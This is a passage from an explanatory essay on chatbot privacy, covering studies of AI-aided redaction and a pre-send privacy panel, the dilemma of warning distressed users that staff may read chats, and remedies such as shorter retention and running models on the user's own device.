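details per message, already about a quarter fewer than the group without editing. Chance could be responsible, but the participants also knew during the interview that an AI would check their answers for private information, which may have made them more careful from the start.

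If so, they became careful about names and places without saying less overall. Messages averaged 17.5 words in the AI-aided group and 17.7 in the group without editing, and the groups did not differ significantly in answer quality or comfort. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that privacy notices will discourage people from talking. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low, and someone describing a suicide attempt might react differently.

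People also edited the personal details around their confessions more than the confessions themselves. With AI help, they changed 47.6 per cent of their messages about education, but almost none about nervousness or hidden use of AI. This makes sense in research, where the aim is to keep the admission while removing details that identify the person. It offers less protection in an ordinary chatbot account, which is linked to an email address even if the user leaves identifying details out of messages. People also made the edits after the conversation, when OpenAI's models had already processed the text.

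*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a privacy panel that intervenes earlier, before a message is sent. The panel appears when a user tries to send a name, address, phone number or similar detail. It offers to remove the detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a false one, and it links to the memory and training settings. Ten computer science students did office tasks, such as summarising documents, first without the panel and then with it.

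Before the study, three of the ten students mentioned masking details as a way to protect themselves. At least a week afterwards, all ten did. There was no comparison group, and answering questions about privacy may also have taught them something. They seem to have learned mainly what they practised with the panel. Beforehand, two students mentioned opting out of training, but only one did afterwards, although the panel had a button for it.

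The students worked with data the researchers supplied, so they had nothing of their own to hide. One did mention telling ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. The panel would not have flagged a message like "I don't think I can go on", because Hadi Nezhad and colleagues built the tool to catch identifiers such as phone numbers, and secrets often contain none.

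### Whether to warn people who need to talk

If a company had its chatbot warn people, as they began to confide in it, that staff might read the conversation, some who badly needed to talk would stop. Without the warning, many would go on talking because they believed that staff could not read it, which the company knew to be false.

The case for not warning users that staff may read their chats is strongest when the user is in danger and the risk to their privacy is small. A suicidal teenager who sees such a warning might fear a visit from the police, close the chat and tell nobody. The virtual-interviewer experiment and the research on suicide-risk surveys both suggest that people hold back when they expect somebody to watch or step in.

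But a truthful warning would describe a milder risk, that a stranger might read the text later. The sealed-envelope surveys and the English referral chatbot show that people will disclose sensitive things even when they know somebody will read them. So an accurate warning may reduce candour less than companies fear, though nobody has tested one on people in crisis.

Some of those who fall silent would also be right to do so. A pilot with depression or a woman seeking an illegal abortion may have more to lose from a stored confession than to gain from a chatbot's sympathy. A company that keeps them talking by leaving them misinformed makes that choice for them, and it benefits from their continued use. People who learn the truth from a court case may also stop trusting services that are confidential.

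Companies do a poor job of warning users that other people may read their chats. OpenAI and Google advise people not to enter sensitive or confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, and Anthropic recommends care with health records. This advice appears in help pages and privacy notices, where somebody in distress is unlikely to look. Anyone who followed it strictly could hardly use a chatbot for emotional support.

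A more useful notice would be specific and offer a choice. Before a first personal conversation, it could explain that software checks chats for signs of danger, that staff may read the ones it flags, that a court can demand stored chats, and that a temporary chat will disappear sooner. It should also say what the company does when someone mentions suicidal thoughts, because people may imagine something worse. If someone discloses a crisis, the chatbot should deal with the danger before explaining data retention.

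Even a good notice can weaken a user's legal position. Rakoff counted the privacy policy against Heppner, and a user who had clicked past a plain warning would find it even harder to claim an expectation of confidentiality. Lawmakers could solve this by basing protection on what the user was seeking help for, rather than on whether the user expected confidentiality.

### Making the privacy real

The dilemma would shrink if the belief were true, and the simplest way to make it closer to true is to delete conversations sooner. For someone who chats every day, Google's default of 18 months leaves about 548 days of conversation for a court, a hacker or a curious relative to find, while a 72-hour limit leaves three.

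If companies keep chats only briefly, software can still check each message as it arrives. But a reviewer could not see that a user's suicidal thoughts had grown more specific over several months, and police investigating a threat might find nothing left to read. Companies would also learn less about how their models fail, because they would have fewer real conversations to study. They could keep flagged chats for longer, as they do now, but then they would again be keeping the most sensitive disclosures longest. A court can also suspend deletion altogether, as the New York Times case showed.

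Running the model on the user's own device goes further, since a company can't hand over a conversation it never receives. People with a powerful enough computer can already do this with open-weight models, which anyone may download. They give up some quality, and someone with access to the computer may still be able to read saved conversations. Rottenberg's friend could have found a log stored on the laptop just as easily, and police can seize a computer.

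No reviewer would see the disclosure either, so nobody could warn a school or check whether a user was safe. The chatbot could still ask about danger and give a crisis number. A detector on the device could alert a contact the user had chosen in advance, but without human review most of its alerts could be false alarms, as in the earlier illustration for ChatGPT. Asking the user before sending an alert could reduce false alarms, but someone who wanted to hide the danger could say no.
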